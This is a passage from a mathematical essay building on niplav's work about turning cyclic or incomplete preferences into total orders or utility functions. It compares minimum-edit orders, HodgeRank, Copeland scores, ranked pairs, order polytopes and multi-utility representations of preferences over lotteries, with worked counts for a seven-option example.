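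The method does not distinguish ties from gaps. niplav represents indifference between x and y by including both x ≻ y and y ≻ x. A total order has to drop one of these, and dropping either takes one edit, as does filling a gap in either direction. An agent who finds seven options equally good therefore has 5,040 minimum-edit orders, as many as an agent with no preferences. Anyone who wants to keep ties has to merge the tied options first.

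### The 49 minimum-edit orders of the example

Removing any one of the five comparisons in the cycle is enough, so we can count the completions for each.

| Comparison given up | What the other six comparisons fix | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| g ≻ b | a, b, c, e, f, g in that order, with d anywhere below c | 4 |
| b ≻ c | c, e, f, g, b in that order, with a above b and d below c | 29 |
| c ≻ e | e, f, g, b, c, d in that order, with a above b | 4 |
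| e ≻ f | f, g, b, c in that order, with a above b, and d and e below c | 6 |
| f ≻ g | a and g above b, then c, then e above f, with d below c | 6 |

Each order reverses exactly one comparison in the cycle, so no order appears in two rows, and the total is 49. niplav's program found the same number by trying all the permutations.

Cutting b ≻ c produces 29 of the 49 orders. The agent compares a only with b, and d only with c. This cut puts c at the top of the chain and b at the bottom, which leaves a and d the most possible positions. The count does not depend on how weakly the agent holds b ≻ c. Treating the five cuts as equally likely gives this one a probability of 20 per cent, while treating the 49 orders as equally likely gives it 59 per cent.

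### Confusion

niplav calls the number of minimum-edit orders the confusion of a relation. The lowest possible value is 1. The highest is n!, which occurs when the agent leaves every pair either unranked or tied.

With two options there are four possible relations. The confusion is 1 for the two in which the agent prefers one option to the other, and 2 for the gap and the tie, so the average is 1.5.

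With three options there are 64 relations. Each pair has a one-way preference in half of them and a gap or a tie in the other half. Whether it is a gap or a tie makes no difference to the count.

- With no one-way preferences (1/8 of the relations), the confusion is 6.
- With one (3/8), it is 3.
- With two (3/8), it is 1 if they form a chain and 2 if they do not, for an average of 1.5.
- With three (1/8), six of the eight tournaments have confusion 1 and the two cycles have confusion 3, again an average of 1.5.

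The overall average is 21/8 = 2.625, and 18 of the 64 relations have a single minimum-edit order. niplav's computer enumeration matches both hand counts and extends them to every relation on four and five options. The figures for six and seven options come from random samples of 90,927 and 1,580 relations.

| Options | Average confusion | Share with one minimum-edit order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
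| 3 | 2.625 | 28.1% |
| 4 | 4.91 | 16.4% |
| 5 | 9.43 | 9.9% |
| 6 (sample) | 18.1 | 6.2% |
| 7 (sample) | 36.4 | 3.6% |

The earlier draft gives other averages, such as 1.875 for two options, which the hand count rules out.

We can also count the relations that have a given total order as their only minimum-edit order. For zero to five options, the counts are 1, 1, 1, 3, 28 and 861. The three relations for the order x, y, z all contain x ≻ y and y ≻ z, and differ in whether x and z form a gap, a tie or the preference x ≻ z. niplav did not find this sequence in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

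Before running the program, niplav thought the average would probably fall as the number of options grew. Instead it roughly doubled with each additional option. niplav now conjectures that it grows without limit but could not prove this, and seven options are too few to settle it.

These averages give equal weight to every possible relation, so about half of the pairs are gaps or ties. Most of the growth comes from those pairs. Five-option tournaments, which have no gaps or ties, average 1.99 Slater orders, compared with 9.43 minimum-edit orders for all five-option relations. An agent that has compared nearly every pair would have much lower confusion than the table suggests.

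### Taking the transitive closure first

niplav's draft also asks whether it matters if one starts from the transitive closure of the relation instead of the relation itself. For the seven-option example it does. The closure puts a above every other option and d below every other option. It also contains a preference in each direction between any two members of the cycle, so none of the stated preferences within the cycle has any effect. The minimum-edit orders of the closure have a first, d last and the other five options in any order, which makes 5! = 120.

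Only five of these 120 orders are among the 49. They are the ones that also list the cycle in its own direction from some starting point, such as a, b, c, e, f, g, d.

One advantage of the closure is that it does not depend on where one cuts the cycle. The agent's preferences lead from a to f, and it seems odd that giving up b ≻ c should leave those two unranked. But the same reasoning also leads from f to b, from b to f, and from b to itself. The closure treats the five options of the cycle as if the agent had expressed no preferences among them, and so it allows the ordering a, b, g, f, e, c, d, which reverses four of the agent's seven preferences.

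### HodgeRank

HodgeRank gives each option a score instead of searching for an order. Jiang, Lim and colleagues designed it in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) for large collections of ratings with many missing values, and niplav applies it to the preferences of a single agent.

Each comparison x ≻ y comes with a strength Y, and the method looks for scores s whose differences match the strengths as closely as possible. It chooses the scores that minimise the sum, over all the comparisons, of

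(s(x) − s(y) − Y)².

If some comparisons are more reliable than others, one can multiply their terms by larger weights. When only the direction of each preference is known, niplav sets every strength and weight to 1.

To find the minimum, we set the derivative with respect to each score to zero. With strengths of 1, this gives one linear equation for each option x:

the sum of s(x) − s(y) over all options y compared with x = wins of x − losses of x.

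In the seven-option example, a has one win and is compared only with b, so s(a) = s(b) + 1. Similarly, s(d) = s(c) − 1. Substituting these into the equations for the cycle shows that each of its five members has the average score of its two neighbours in the cycle. This is possible only if all five scores are equal. Setting them to zero gives a score of 1 for a, 0 for b, c, e, f and g, and −1 for d. Breaking the ties in every possible way gives the same 120 orders as before.

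The method gives the options in the cycle equal scores because squaring penalises one large error more than several small ones. With equal scores, each of the five comparisons misses its target by 1, so the squared errors total 5. If the scores instead fell by 1 at each step from c to b, four comparisons would fit exactly, but b ≻ c would miss by 5, giving a squared error of 25. Jiang and colleagues also discuss minimising absolute errors instead of squares. Here the two solutions would tie under that rule, since each has a total absolute error of 5.

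#### What is left over

The residual is the part of the data that the scores do not explain. Jiang and colleagues call its size a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If the residual is large, cycles dominate the data and no ranking fits them well.

They divide the residual further using Hodge theory, a branch of geometry. The comparisons split into three parts:

1. a gradient part, which consists of the differences between the scores
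2. a curl part, which consists of inconsistencies around triangles, meaning sets of three options that have all been compared with one another
3. a harmonic part, which is consistent around every triangle but not around some longer cycle.

The three parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the data. In the seven-option example the total is 7. The gradient part accounts for 2, from a ≻ b and c ≻ d. The other 5 is entirely harmonic, because no three options have all been compared with one another. If the agent had compared every pair, there would be no harmonic part, because on complete data every inconsistency shows up in some triangle.

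A large curl with a small harmonic part suggests that the ranking is reliable for options far apart but not for close neighbours. Jiang and colleagues give the example of gourmets who cannot agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first.

When every preference has strength 1, the residual is hard to interpret because it can be above zero even if the preferences are consistent. Suppose an agent has x ≻ y, y ≻ z and x ≻ z. The scores are 2/3, 0 and −2/3, which give the right order, but no scores can make all three differences equal to 1. The residual is 1/9 of the total. For a complete ranking of n options, this share is 1 − 2(n + 1)/(3n), which approaches one third as n grows. For seven options it is 24 per cent, so we should compare the example's 71 per cent with that, not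 with zero.

#### Advantages and drawbacks

HodgeRank requires solving n linear equations, which takes on the order of n³ steps, whereas finding a minimum-edit order is NP-hard. If a chain of comparisons, regardless of direction, connects every two options, the scores are unique up to an added constant. With complete data from several sources, HodgeRank gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points according to position.

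However, HodgeRank also fills gaps in ways the agent's preferences do not support. If we remove b ≻ c from the seven-option example, the other six comparisons have 29 completions. HodgeRank gives c a score of 0, d and e −1, f −2, a and g −3, and b −4, which leaves only four of these completions. It places a level with g because each is one comparison above b, but the agent never compared a with g, and its preferences give no reason to think that a is only slightly better than b.

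Strengths can also produce a tie where the agent has a clear preference. With the strengths that gave Maurice the Kemeny ranking home, Rome, mountains, HodgeRank scores home and Rome 1/3 each and the mountains −2/3, although he prefers home to Rome with strength 2.

A more serious problem is that HodgeRank can reverse a preference in a relation without cycles. Suppose an agent has ten options: four top options, four middle options, x and y. It prefers each top option to each middle option, each middle option to x, and all nine other options to y. It has no other preferences. HodgeRank scores the top options at 0.56, the middle options at −0.30, x at −1.04 and y at −1.00, so it ranks y above x, although y loses to every other option, including x. Since x has one win and four losses, its score differences must add up to −3, and they do, because 4 × (−0.74) − 0.04 = −3.

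This example also refutes a conjecture of niplav's. If the options split into two groups, and the agent prefers everything in the first to everything in the second, a good rule should rank the whole first group above the second. Minimum-edit orders always do, because moving the first group above the second without changing the order inside either can only remove reversals. niplav conjectured that HodgeRank does too, after testing every relation on up to 5 options and 65,536 random relations of each size from 6 to 13. In the example, the first group is everything except y. Random relations rarely split this way, which probably explains why the tests missed such a counterexample.

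### Copeland scores, ranked pairs and dropping options

#### Copeland scores

A Copeland score is an option's number of wins minus its number of losses. In a tournament, Copeland scores give the same ranking as HodgeRank with strengths of 1, because each HodgeRank score is then the Copeland score divided by n.

With gaps, the two rules differ. In the seven-option example, a and c have Copeland scores of 1, e, f and g have 0, and b and d have −1, so there are 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 ways to break the ties. Some people count only wins, which gives the same ranking as Copeland scores in every tournament, but here it puts c first with two wins, d last with none, and the other five in a tie.

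Copeland scores are easy to calculate and explain, but they don't account for how good the defeated options are. The orders they give can also differ from the Slater orders, even without gaps. In a seven-option tournament by Bermond, the option with the most wins doesn't come first in any Slater order. *Maximum distance between Slater orders and Copeland orders of tournaments* (2011) studies how far apart the two kinds of order can be.

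#### Ranked pairs

Nicolaus Tideman introduced ranked pairs in 1987 as a voting rule. It goes through the comparisons from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it would form a cycle with those already accepted. The rule therefore rejects a preference for x over y only if a chain of preferences at least as strong leads from y to x. Usefully, one can show the agent this chain as the reason for overruling the preference.

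If all the comparisons are equally strong, the result depends on the sequence in which we consider them. In the seven-option example, the rule rejects whichever comparison in the cycle comes last. Considering the comparisons in every possible sequence and completing each result gives the same 49 orders as the minimum-edit method.

The two rules agree here only because there is a single cycle. Suppose instead that an agent has p ≻ q, q ≻ s, p ≻ r, r ≻ s and s ≻ p. Since s ≻ p lies on both cycles, the minimum-edit method removes it, leaving two orders: p, q, r, s and p, r, q, s. Ranked pairs also allows the agent to keep s ≻ p and give up one preference from each of the chains p ≻ q ≻ s and p ≻ r ≻ s. There are four ways to do so, which add six orders, for a total of eight.

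Now let s ≻ p have strength 3 and the other preferences strength 2. The Kemeny rankings are again the two orders with p first and s last, because keeping s ≻ p would mean reversing other preferences with a total strength of at least 4. Ranked pairs accepts s ≻ p first, which leaves only the other six orders, so the two rules now have no order in common.

#### Dropping options

One can also break cycles by dropping options instead of comparisons. In the seven-option example, dropping any one of b, c, e, f and g is enough. The remaining six options have 24 completions without b, 24 without c, 3 without e, 4 without f and 3 without g, for a total of 58. This approach reverses none of the agent's preferences, but it leaves one option unranked. It makes the most sense when the agent's idea of some option is confused.

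A minimal deletion is a set of options whose removal leaves no cycle, where restoring any one of them would bring a cycle back. In a tournament, each minimal deletion leaves exactly one order of the remaining options. Mnich and Teutrine, in *Improved bounds for minimal feedback vertex sets in tournaments*, prove that a tournament on n options has at most 1.5949ⁿ minimal deletions. Serge Gaspers and Mnich had already found tournaments with 21^(n/7), or about 1.5448ⁿ, minimal deletions, which is 21³ = 9,261 for 21 options. Mnich and Teutrine show that 21^(n/7) is the exact maximum for tournaments in which every option has the same number of wins. Their proof also gives an algorithm that lists all the minimal deletions in about 1.5949ⁿ steps.

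These numbers grow much more slowly than the largest number of Slater orders, which is at least about 2.28ⁿ. But dropping options doesn't necessarily leave less undecided, since the agent still has to decide where the dropped options belong.

### How far the rules disagree

The table shows the results for the seven-option example.

| Rule | Orders |
|---|---|
| Minimum edit | 49 |
| Ranked pairs, with equal strengths and every sequence allowed | 49 |
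| Transitive closure first | 120 |
| HodgeRank, with ties broken in every way | 120 |
| Copeland scores, with ties broken in every way | 24 |
| Dropping one option | 58, of six options each |

The first five rules give three different sets of orders, which together contain 179 orders. Only one order, a, c, e, f, g, b, d, belongs to all three sets. This overlap depends on which rules we include, so it doesn't show that the order is the best supported. An agent who does not know which rule to use has 179 orders to choose from, more than under any single rule.

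Rules can also disagree completely about the best option. A Banks winner of a tournament is an option that comes first in the order left by some minimal deletion of options. *A 16-vertex Tournament for Which Banks Set and Slater Set Are Disjoint* (Charon, Hudry and Woirgard, 1997) gives a tournament on 16 options in which no Banks winner comes first in any Slater order. A later paper gives one with 14 options. In such a tournament, reversing as few preferences as possible never leads to the same first choice as a minimal deletion.

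niplav compares rules by whether they respect the parts of an agent's preferences that are already consistent. Suppose someone has consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but not among foods in general. One might want every consistent set of options that cannot be enlarged to keep its ranking in at least one of the final orders. The minimum-edit method fails this test in the example with p, q, r and s. The agent's preference for s over p is consistent on its own, and adding q or r to the pair creates a cycle, but both minimum-edit orders put p above s.

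In niplav's tests on all relations with five options, the minimum-edit method preserved an average of 97 per cent of these sets and HodgeRank 93 per cent. The 97 per cent may be slightly too high, because for three options niplav reports an average of 99.5 per cent and a hand count gives 99.0 per cent. The test also favours HodgeRank, since it treats a preference that becomes a tie as preserved.

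Ranked pairs passes the test if we treat all comparisons as equally strong and allow every sequence, because we can always consider the preferences within a given consistent set first. This produces many orders, which niplav proves is unavoidable. Suppose an agent has k cycles of three options, ranked so that it prefers everything in a higher cycle to everything in a lower one. The largest consistent sets contain two options from each cycle, so there are 3ᵏ of them. A total order can keep only two of the three preferences in each cycle, so it preserves at most 2ᵏ of these sets. Any rule that passes the test therefore needs at least 1.5ᵏ orders. For 20 cycles, or 60 options, that is more than 3,300.

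When a repair rule returns several orders, niplav suggests treating them as voters and combining them with a voting rule. Another suggestion is to treat them as rival moral theories and use a method for decisions under moral uncertainty. Either would give a more definite answer, but the agent would then have to choose the voting rule or the method.

Some cycles may not need to be repaired into a single order. Jiang and colleagues point out that cycles need not be errors, and that even one person can have them when judging by several criteria, as Mr Jones does. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, whose repeated answers can form cycles because they mix several orderings. A statistical model that allows for this can recover the separate orderings from the pooled answers.

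Repairing the pooled relation may not recover the rankings that produced it. In the seven-option tournament that came from three sources, the third source's ranking was not one of the Slater orders. An agent that switched between those three rankings would be consistent each time, but the smallest repair of its pooled choices would rule out one of the rankings it uses.

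## From orders to utility functions: measuring a continuum

So far we have counted total orders, but a total order does not determine how an agent chooses between gambles. Take the person who ranks tea over coffee over milk. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can set milk at 0 and tea at 1, but coffee can still have any value in between. Suppose this person chooses by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, and can have either a coffee or a coin toss between tea and milk. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5, so they will take the coffee if its utility is higher and the coin toss if it is lower. Utility functions that share an order can therefore lead to different choices. There are infinitely many of these functions, so we can't count them, but we can measure the volume of the set they form.

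### The order polytope

A utility function that gives each of n options a value between 0 and 1 corresponds to a point in an n-dimensional cube with volume 1. The order polytope of a partial order is the part of the cube where u(x) ≥ u(y) whenever x ≻ y. With two options and one preference, it is half of a square.

In 1986 Richard Stanley showed that the order polytope has volume N(P)/n!, where N(P) is the number of completions. The proof cuts the cube into equal pieces.

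1. Ignore the points where two options have the same utility. They lie on finitely many flat slices, which have no volume.
2. Every other point ranks the options in exactly one total order. This divides the cube into n! pieces, one for each order.
3. Exchanging the utilities of two options reflects the cube onto itself and moves one piece exactly onto another. Repeated exchanges lead from any order to any other, so all the pieces have the same volume, 1/n!.
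4. A piece lies inside the polytope if its order keeps every comparison, and outside if it breaks one. The polytope therefore consists of N(P) pieces.

Ana's three completions take up half (3/6) of the cube. Without b ≻ c, the seven-option example has 29 completions, which take up about 0.6 per cent (29/5,040) of its cube.

In the cube, the best option can have a utility below 1 and the worst can have one above 0. Fixing these utilities at 1 and 0 does not change the share. With seven options, there are 42 ways to choose the best and the worst. Each leaves five free utilities, whose 5! = 120 orders all have the same volume. This again gives 42 × 120 = 5,040 equal pieces, 29 of which belong to the example.

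Utility functions can be counted if only whole-number grades are allowed. With grades from 1 to 10, 16,752 of the ten million possible assignments satisfy all six comparisons in the example, or 0.17 per cent. With grades from 1 to 100, about 518 billion of 100 trillion do, or 0.52 per cent. The number depends on how fine the grades are, but the share approaches 29/5,040 as they get finer. Chan and Pak give the general rule that, with t grades, the number grows like N(P)tⁿ/n!.

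Stanley found that a second shape, the chain polytope, has the same volume. The map from the first shape to the second replaces each option's utility with its lead over the best option that the agent ranks below it, or leaves the utility unchanged if there is no such option. This preserves volume because it only subtracts from each utility an amount that depends on lower options. The leads are never negative, and they add up to at most 1 along any chain of preferences. These conditions depend only on which options form chains, not on which end of a chain is better. The number of completions is therefore the same for any two partial orders that rank the same pairs, even if they rank them in different directions.

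### Other spreads of utilities

Reading these volumes as probabilities assumes that the utilities are spread uniformly over the cube. The proof needs only the weaker assumption that swapping the utilities of any two options doesn't change the probabilities. The share would therefore still be 29/5,040 if we drew all seven utilities independently from any single continuous distribution, such as one concentrated near 1.

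The shares do change if some options are more closely related than others. Under the uniform spread, each of Ana's three completions has a share of one third. But S⁺ and S are the same week by the sea, with and without breakfast, so their utilities are probably close together. Suppose the utilities of S and H are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and breakfast always adds 0.1. The shares are then:

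- S⁺, S, H: 50 per cent
- H, S⁺, S: 40.5 per cent
- S⁺, H, S: 9.5 per cent.

The last order is now rare because the walking holiday has to fall in the narrow gap between the two seaside holidays. There are still three completions, but the uniform spread gave them equal shares only because it allowed breakfast to matter as much as the choice between sea and hills.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

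An agent reveals more than an order if it also has preferences over lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed which preferences over lotteries are equivalent to having a utility function. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists five axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes. The other three are:

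- **Continuity.** If A ≻ B ≻ C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.
- **Independence.** If A is at least as good as B, then a lottery that gives A with some probability and otherwise C is at least as good as one that gives B with the same probability and otherwise C.
- **Reduction.** If two lotteries lead to the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities, the agent is indifferent between them, even if one of them has more stages.

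An agent satisfies all five conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. For example, to measure the utility of coffee on a scale where milk is 0 and tea is 1, we look for a lottery between tea and milk that the agent finds exactly as good as coffee. If this lottery gives tea with probability 1/5, coffee has utility 0.2.

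Such an agent corresponds to a single point once we have fixed the worst and best options at 0 and 1. An agent that has ranked seven options but has no preferences over lotteries corresponds to a five-dimensional region of volume 1/120. (Whether an agent has to satisfy the axioms is a question for a later section.)

### Incomplete preferences over lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, dropped the axiom and looked for a single utility function that respects every strict preference, so that p ≻ q implies that p has the higher expected utility. Aumann (1964) corrected one of the theorems, which was false as stated but holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences.

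McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) point out in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that one such function does not fully describe an incomplete preference. Suppose our tea drinker can have either coffee or a lottery between tea and milk. They prefer coffee if the chance of tea is at most 30 per cent, prefer the lottery if it is at least 60 per cent, and have no preference in between. A utility of 0.45 for coffee respects all these preferences, but it also ranks coffee above a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of tea, although they have no preference between the two.

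We can describe the preferences exactly with two utility functions, one that gives coffee 0.3 and one that gives it 0.6. This person finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when both functions do. In general, a set U of utility functions represents a preference relation over lotteries if

p ≿ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p under u. This is called a multi-utility representation. One can think of the members of U as a committee that acts only when it is unanimous, or as the tastes that an agent thinks it might turn out to have. Caspar Hare's "coherent completions" are utility functions of this kind.

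Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that such a set of utility functions exists for a broad class of lotteries if the preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. They asked whether the same is true for lotteries with finitely many outcomes drawn from an arbitrary set. Leonetti (2022) showed in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* that it is true if there are finitely or countably many possible outcomes, but can fail if there are uncountably many. So with finitely many outcomes, dropping completeness means replacing one utility function with a set of them.

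The set is not unique. We could add to our tea drinker's set a function that gives coffee 0.5 without changing any preference, because any comparison on which the functions with 0.3 and 0.6 agree also holds for every value in between. We could also change the zero or unit of either function. McCarthy and colleagues state that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same larger set. The larger set generated by U contains every sum of constant functions and non-negative multiples of functions in U, together with the limits of these sums.

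The number of functions in U therefore doesn't measure how incomplete the preferences are. A set of two functions describes the tea drinker's preferences, but so does the infinite set of functions that give coffee a value between 0.3 and 0.6. If all the functions have the same best and worst options, we can instead set the values of those options to 1 and 0 and measure the region that mixtures of the functions fill. For the tea drinker, this region is an interval of length 0.3. With more options, the region may have a curved boundary, and then no finite U can describe the preferences.

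### Counting again with finitely many lotteries

If the agent only needs to rank a finite list of lotteries, we can count completions again. The expected utility of a lottery is a weighted sum of the utilities of its outcomes, so the utility functions that rate two lotteries equally form a plane, or a hyperplane in higher dimensions. The first lottery has higher expected utility for functions on one side, and the second has higher expected utility for functions on the other. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015) describes the same relationship in the space of lotteries, where each utility function points toward better lotteries. Together, the planes cut the space of utility functions into regions, and each region corresponds to one complete ranking of the lotteries.

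Suppose an agent ranks four options w, x, y, z. We fix u(w) = 1 and u(z) = 0, and write s for u(x) and t for u(y). The possible utility functions are the points of a triangle with 1 > s > t > 0. Now add an even-odds gamble between w and z, which has expected utility 0.5. The lines s = 0.5 and t = 0.5 divide the triangle into three regions:

- the gamble ranks above x (s < 0.5), with a quarter of the area
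- the gamble ranks between x and y (s > 0.5 > t), with half of the area
- the gamble ranks below y (t > 0.5), with a quarter of the area.

Treating the gamble as just another option between w and z also gives three completions, but each would have a share of one third.

If we add all six even-odds gambles between two different options, there are ten things to rank. Most comparisons follow from independence. For example, a gamble between w and y is better than one between x and y. Five comparisons remain open, and each is a line across the triangle:

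| Comparison | Line where the two are equally good |
|---|---|
| x or a gamble between w and y | 2s = 1 + t |
| x or a gamble between w and z | 2s = 1 |
| y or a gamble between w and z | 2t = 1 |
| y or a gamble between x and z | 2t = s |
| a gamble between x and y or one between w and z | s + t = 1 |

With no lines, the triangle is one region. Each line adds one region, and each point inside the triangle where lines cross adds one fewer than the number of lines through it. Two lines cross at s = 3/4, t = 1/2, two at s = 1/2, t = 1/4, and three at s = 2/3, t = 1/3. The five lines therefore divide the triangle into 1 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 10 regions.

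If we treated the gambles as separate options and kept only the comparisons that follow from the ranking of w, x, y and z, there would be 12 completions. Two of these are impossible because three of the lines meet at one point. If the agent prefers a gamble between x and z over y, then s > 2t. If it also prefers a gamble between x and y over one between w and z, then s + t > 1. Adding the two inequalities gives 2s > 1 + t, so the agent must also prefer x over a gamble between w and y. One of the impossible rankings breaks this rule, and the other breaks the same rule with all three preferences reversed.

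Of the ten regions, two each cover a sixth of the triangle, four each cover an eighth, and four each cover a twenty-fourth. If the agent now states that it prefers x to a gamble between w and z, eight of the ten rankings remain, but they cover three quarters of the area.

#### How the number of regions grows

If d utilities are free, m planes create at most

(m choose 0) + (m choose 1) + … + (m choose d)

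regions. Each new plane adds one region for every piece into which the earlier planes cut it, so the formula follows by induction on m and d. For five lines and two free utilities it gives 16. The triangle contains only ten regions because some of the lines cross on its edges or outside it, and three of them meet at a single point.

The bound is far smaller than the number of orders when there are many lotteries and few options. With four ranked options and 100 lotteries, there are 4,950 lines and at most 12,253,726 regions, but 100! (about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷) orders. The sorting paper *Threesomes, Degenerates, and Love Triangles* (2014) uses the same link between orders and regions. It cites Michael Fredman's result that n items with only Π possible orders can be sorted with 2n + log₂ Π comparisons. An agent with a utility function could therefore reveal its ranking of the 100 lotteries in about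 224 comparisons, whereas sorting 100 unrelated items takes at least 525 in the worst case.

The last column of the table, taken from sequence *A237749* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), gives the number of regions when the agent has ranked n options and compares all of them and all the even-odds gambles between two of them. The third column gives the number of completions if we ignore expected utility and keep only the comparisons that follow from the ranking of the options.

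| Ranked options | Options and gambles | Completions | Completions with a utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 | 286 | 114 |
| 6 | 21 | 33,592 | 2,608 |
| 7 | 28 | 23,178,480 | 107,498 |

For seven options, fewer than 0.5 per cent of the completions come from a utility function, but that still leaves 107,498 ways to rank the gambles for an agent that has ranked all seven options. In the seven-option example without b ≻ c, each of the 29 completions allows this many rankings, for a total of 29 × 107,498 = 3,117,442. If the agent only compares gambles between two different options, and never a gamble with a sure option, each order of the seven options allows 4,680 rankings (OEIS *A231085*).

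These numbers depend on how the planes meet, and one way to find them is to count points instead of regions. For four options and gambles between two different ones, there are nine planes, six where two options have equal utility and three where two gambles with no option in common do. For a large prime q, there are q(q − 1)(q − 3)(q − 5) ways to assign each option a number from 0 to q − 1 so that none of the nine equalities holds modulo q. By a theorem of Thomas Zaslavsky, substituting q = −1 into this polynomial and ignoring the sign gives the number of regions. The result is 48, or two for each of the 24 orders of the options, which matches the OEIS entry for four options. *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements* studies the same planes for a psychological model in which people rank options by how close they are to their own ideal. The polynomial splits into simple factors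 like these for up to seven options, but not for eight.

For other lists of lotteries, a computer can test whether a given ranking is possible. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) uses linear programming to find which orders of the lotteries in an experiment are compatible with expected utility. The program looks for utilities that give each lottery in the ranking a higher expected utility than the next. Testing all n! orders would be slow, but one can add the planes one at a time and use the same kind of test to find which existing regions each new plane splits.

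### Cyclic preferences over lotteries

Cycles are harder to repair when the preferences are over lotteries. niplav considers two ways to represent such preferences and finds neither satisfactory. The first assigns a strength to each comparison between two options, as in HodgeRank. The strengths correspond to a utility function if they add up along chains, meaning that an agent who prefers α to β by 2 and β to γ by 3 also prefers α to γ by 5. If they do not add up, the HodgeRank scores can serve as utilities.

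But a single strength for each pair cannot represent every inconsistency. niplav gives the example of an agent that prefers a 75 per cent chance of α to a 25 per cent chance, with β as the other outcome, but also prefers a 30 per cent chance of α to a 70 per cent chance. The first preference implies that α is better than β, and the second that β is better than α. Recording a strength in each direction would still not show which lotteries the agent prefers to which others.

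The second representation is an arbitrary relation over all lotteries. It can express any inconsistency, but it may be infinitely large and have no short description. An agent could prefer one lottery to another because its probabilities are computable. niplav found no method for repairing such relations.

If the agent has compared only finitely many lotteries, we can extend the minimum-edit rule by looking for the regions that reverse the fewest of the agent's comparisons. The Allais paradox, which experiments have often found, is a small example. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. By independence, the first preference implies the opposite of the second, so the two form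 a cycle.

Let winning nothing have utility 0, $5 million utility 1 and $1 million utility m. The first preference requires m > 0.89m + 0.1, so m > 10/11. The second requires 0.1 > 0.11m, so m < 10/11. Reversing either preference removes the contradiction, so there are two smallest repairs. But if m is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, reversing the first preference leaves 91 per cent of its possible values, while reversing the second leaves only 9 per cent. With few options, this method remains practical for long lists of comparisons, because the number of regions grows only as a power of the number of planes.

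Some cyclic preferences over lotteries have an exact representation that does not repair them. Leonetti proves that a relation satisfies independence, and counts every lottery as at least as good as itself, exactly when there is a family of sets of utility functions such that

p ≿ q exactly when every set in the family contains some u with E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u].

Suppose each of Mr Jones's three criteria has its own utility function, and let the family consist of the three possible pairs of these functions. Every pair contains a function that gives p at least as much utility as q exactly when at least two of the three functions do. This is his majority rule, extended to lotteries over properties, and it keeps the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. The Allais preferences have no such representation, because they violate independence.

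## Reading a count: how much of the goal is left open

The minimum-edit rule leaves the seven-option agent with 49 orders. Each one reverses a single comparison in the cycle and fills in the missing comparisons. Whether 49 is a lot depends on how many orders there were to begin with, how much the 49 have in common, and which decision the ranking is for.

### Counts in bits

A yes-or-no question can at best halve the number of possible orders, so k answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. The base-2 logarithm of a count, measured in bits, is therefore a lower limit on the number of questions needed to identify one order in the worst case. Seven options with no comparisons leave log₂ 5,040 = 12.3 bits open. The 49 orders leave 5.6 bits open, so the agent's seven comparisons settle 6.7 bits despite the cycle.

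Five questions have only 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of answers, so they can't always identify one of 49 orders. Six are enough if we choose them well. We first ask the agent to rank a against c, because 25 of the orders put a higher and 24 put c higher. If the agent chooses c, the remaining 24 orders all start with c and rank e, f, g and b in that order. In these orders, a can be anywhere between c and b, and d can be anywhere below c. Two questions locate a among its four possible places, and three more locate d among its six. If the agent chooses a, five more questions are also enough, starting with c against f. Some of the later questions ask whether the agent wants to keep a preference it has already stated, such as e ≻ f.

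The lower limit is not always achievable. Without b ≻ c, the relation has 29 completions, or 4.9 bits, so the lower limit is five questions. But the most even question, a against f, splits the 29 into 17 and 12. Four more questions can separate at most 16 orders, so this agent also needs six.

Where the ordering has a gap, the agent has no preference to reveal and has to form one, so the number of questions measures how many decisions it still has to make.

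### The 1/3–2/3 conjecture

Ana has three possible completions: S⁺, S, H; S⁺, H, S; and H, S⁺, S. Whichever of her two gaps we ask about, one answer leaves one completion and the other leaves two. The 1/3–2/3 conjecture, which Sergey Kislitsyn made in 1968 and Michael Fredman later proposed independently, is that every partial order with at least one gap has a pair x, y such that x is above y in at least a third and at most two thirds of the completions. The *balance constant* of a partial order is the smaller of the two shares for its most evenly split pair. It is 1/3 for Ana, the lowest value the conjecture allows, and 12/29, or about 0.41, for the seven options without b ≻ c.

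Jeff Kahn and Michael Saks proved in 1984 that the balance constant is always at least 3/11, or about 0.273. Their proof also shows how to find a good question, because if two unranked options have average ranks that differ by at most 1, each is above the other in at least 3/11 of the completions. In the 29 completions, a has an average rank of 3.4 and f of 4.0, so this method leads to the question we found above. In 1995, Graham Brightwell, Stefan Felsner and William Trotter raised the 3/11 bound to (5 − √5)/10, or about 0.276.

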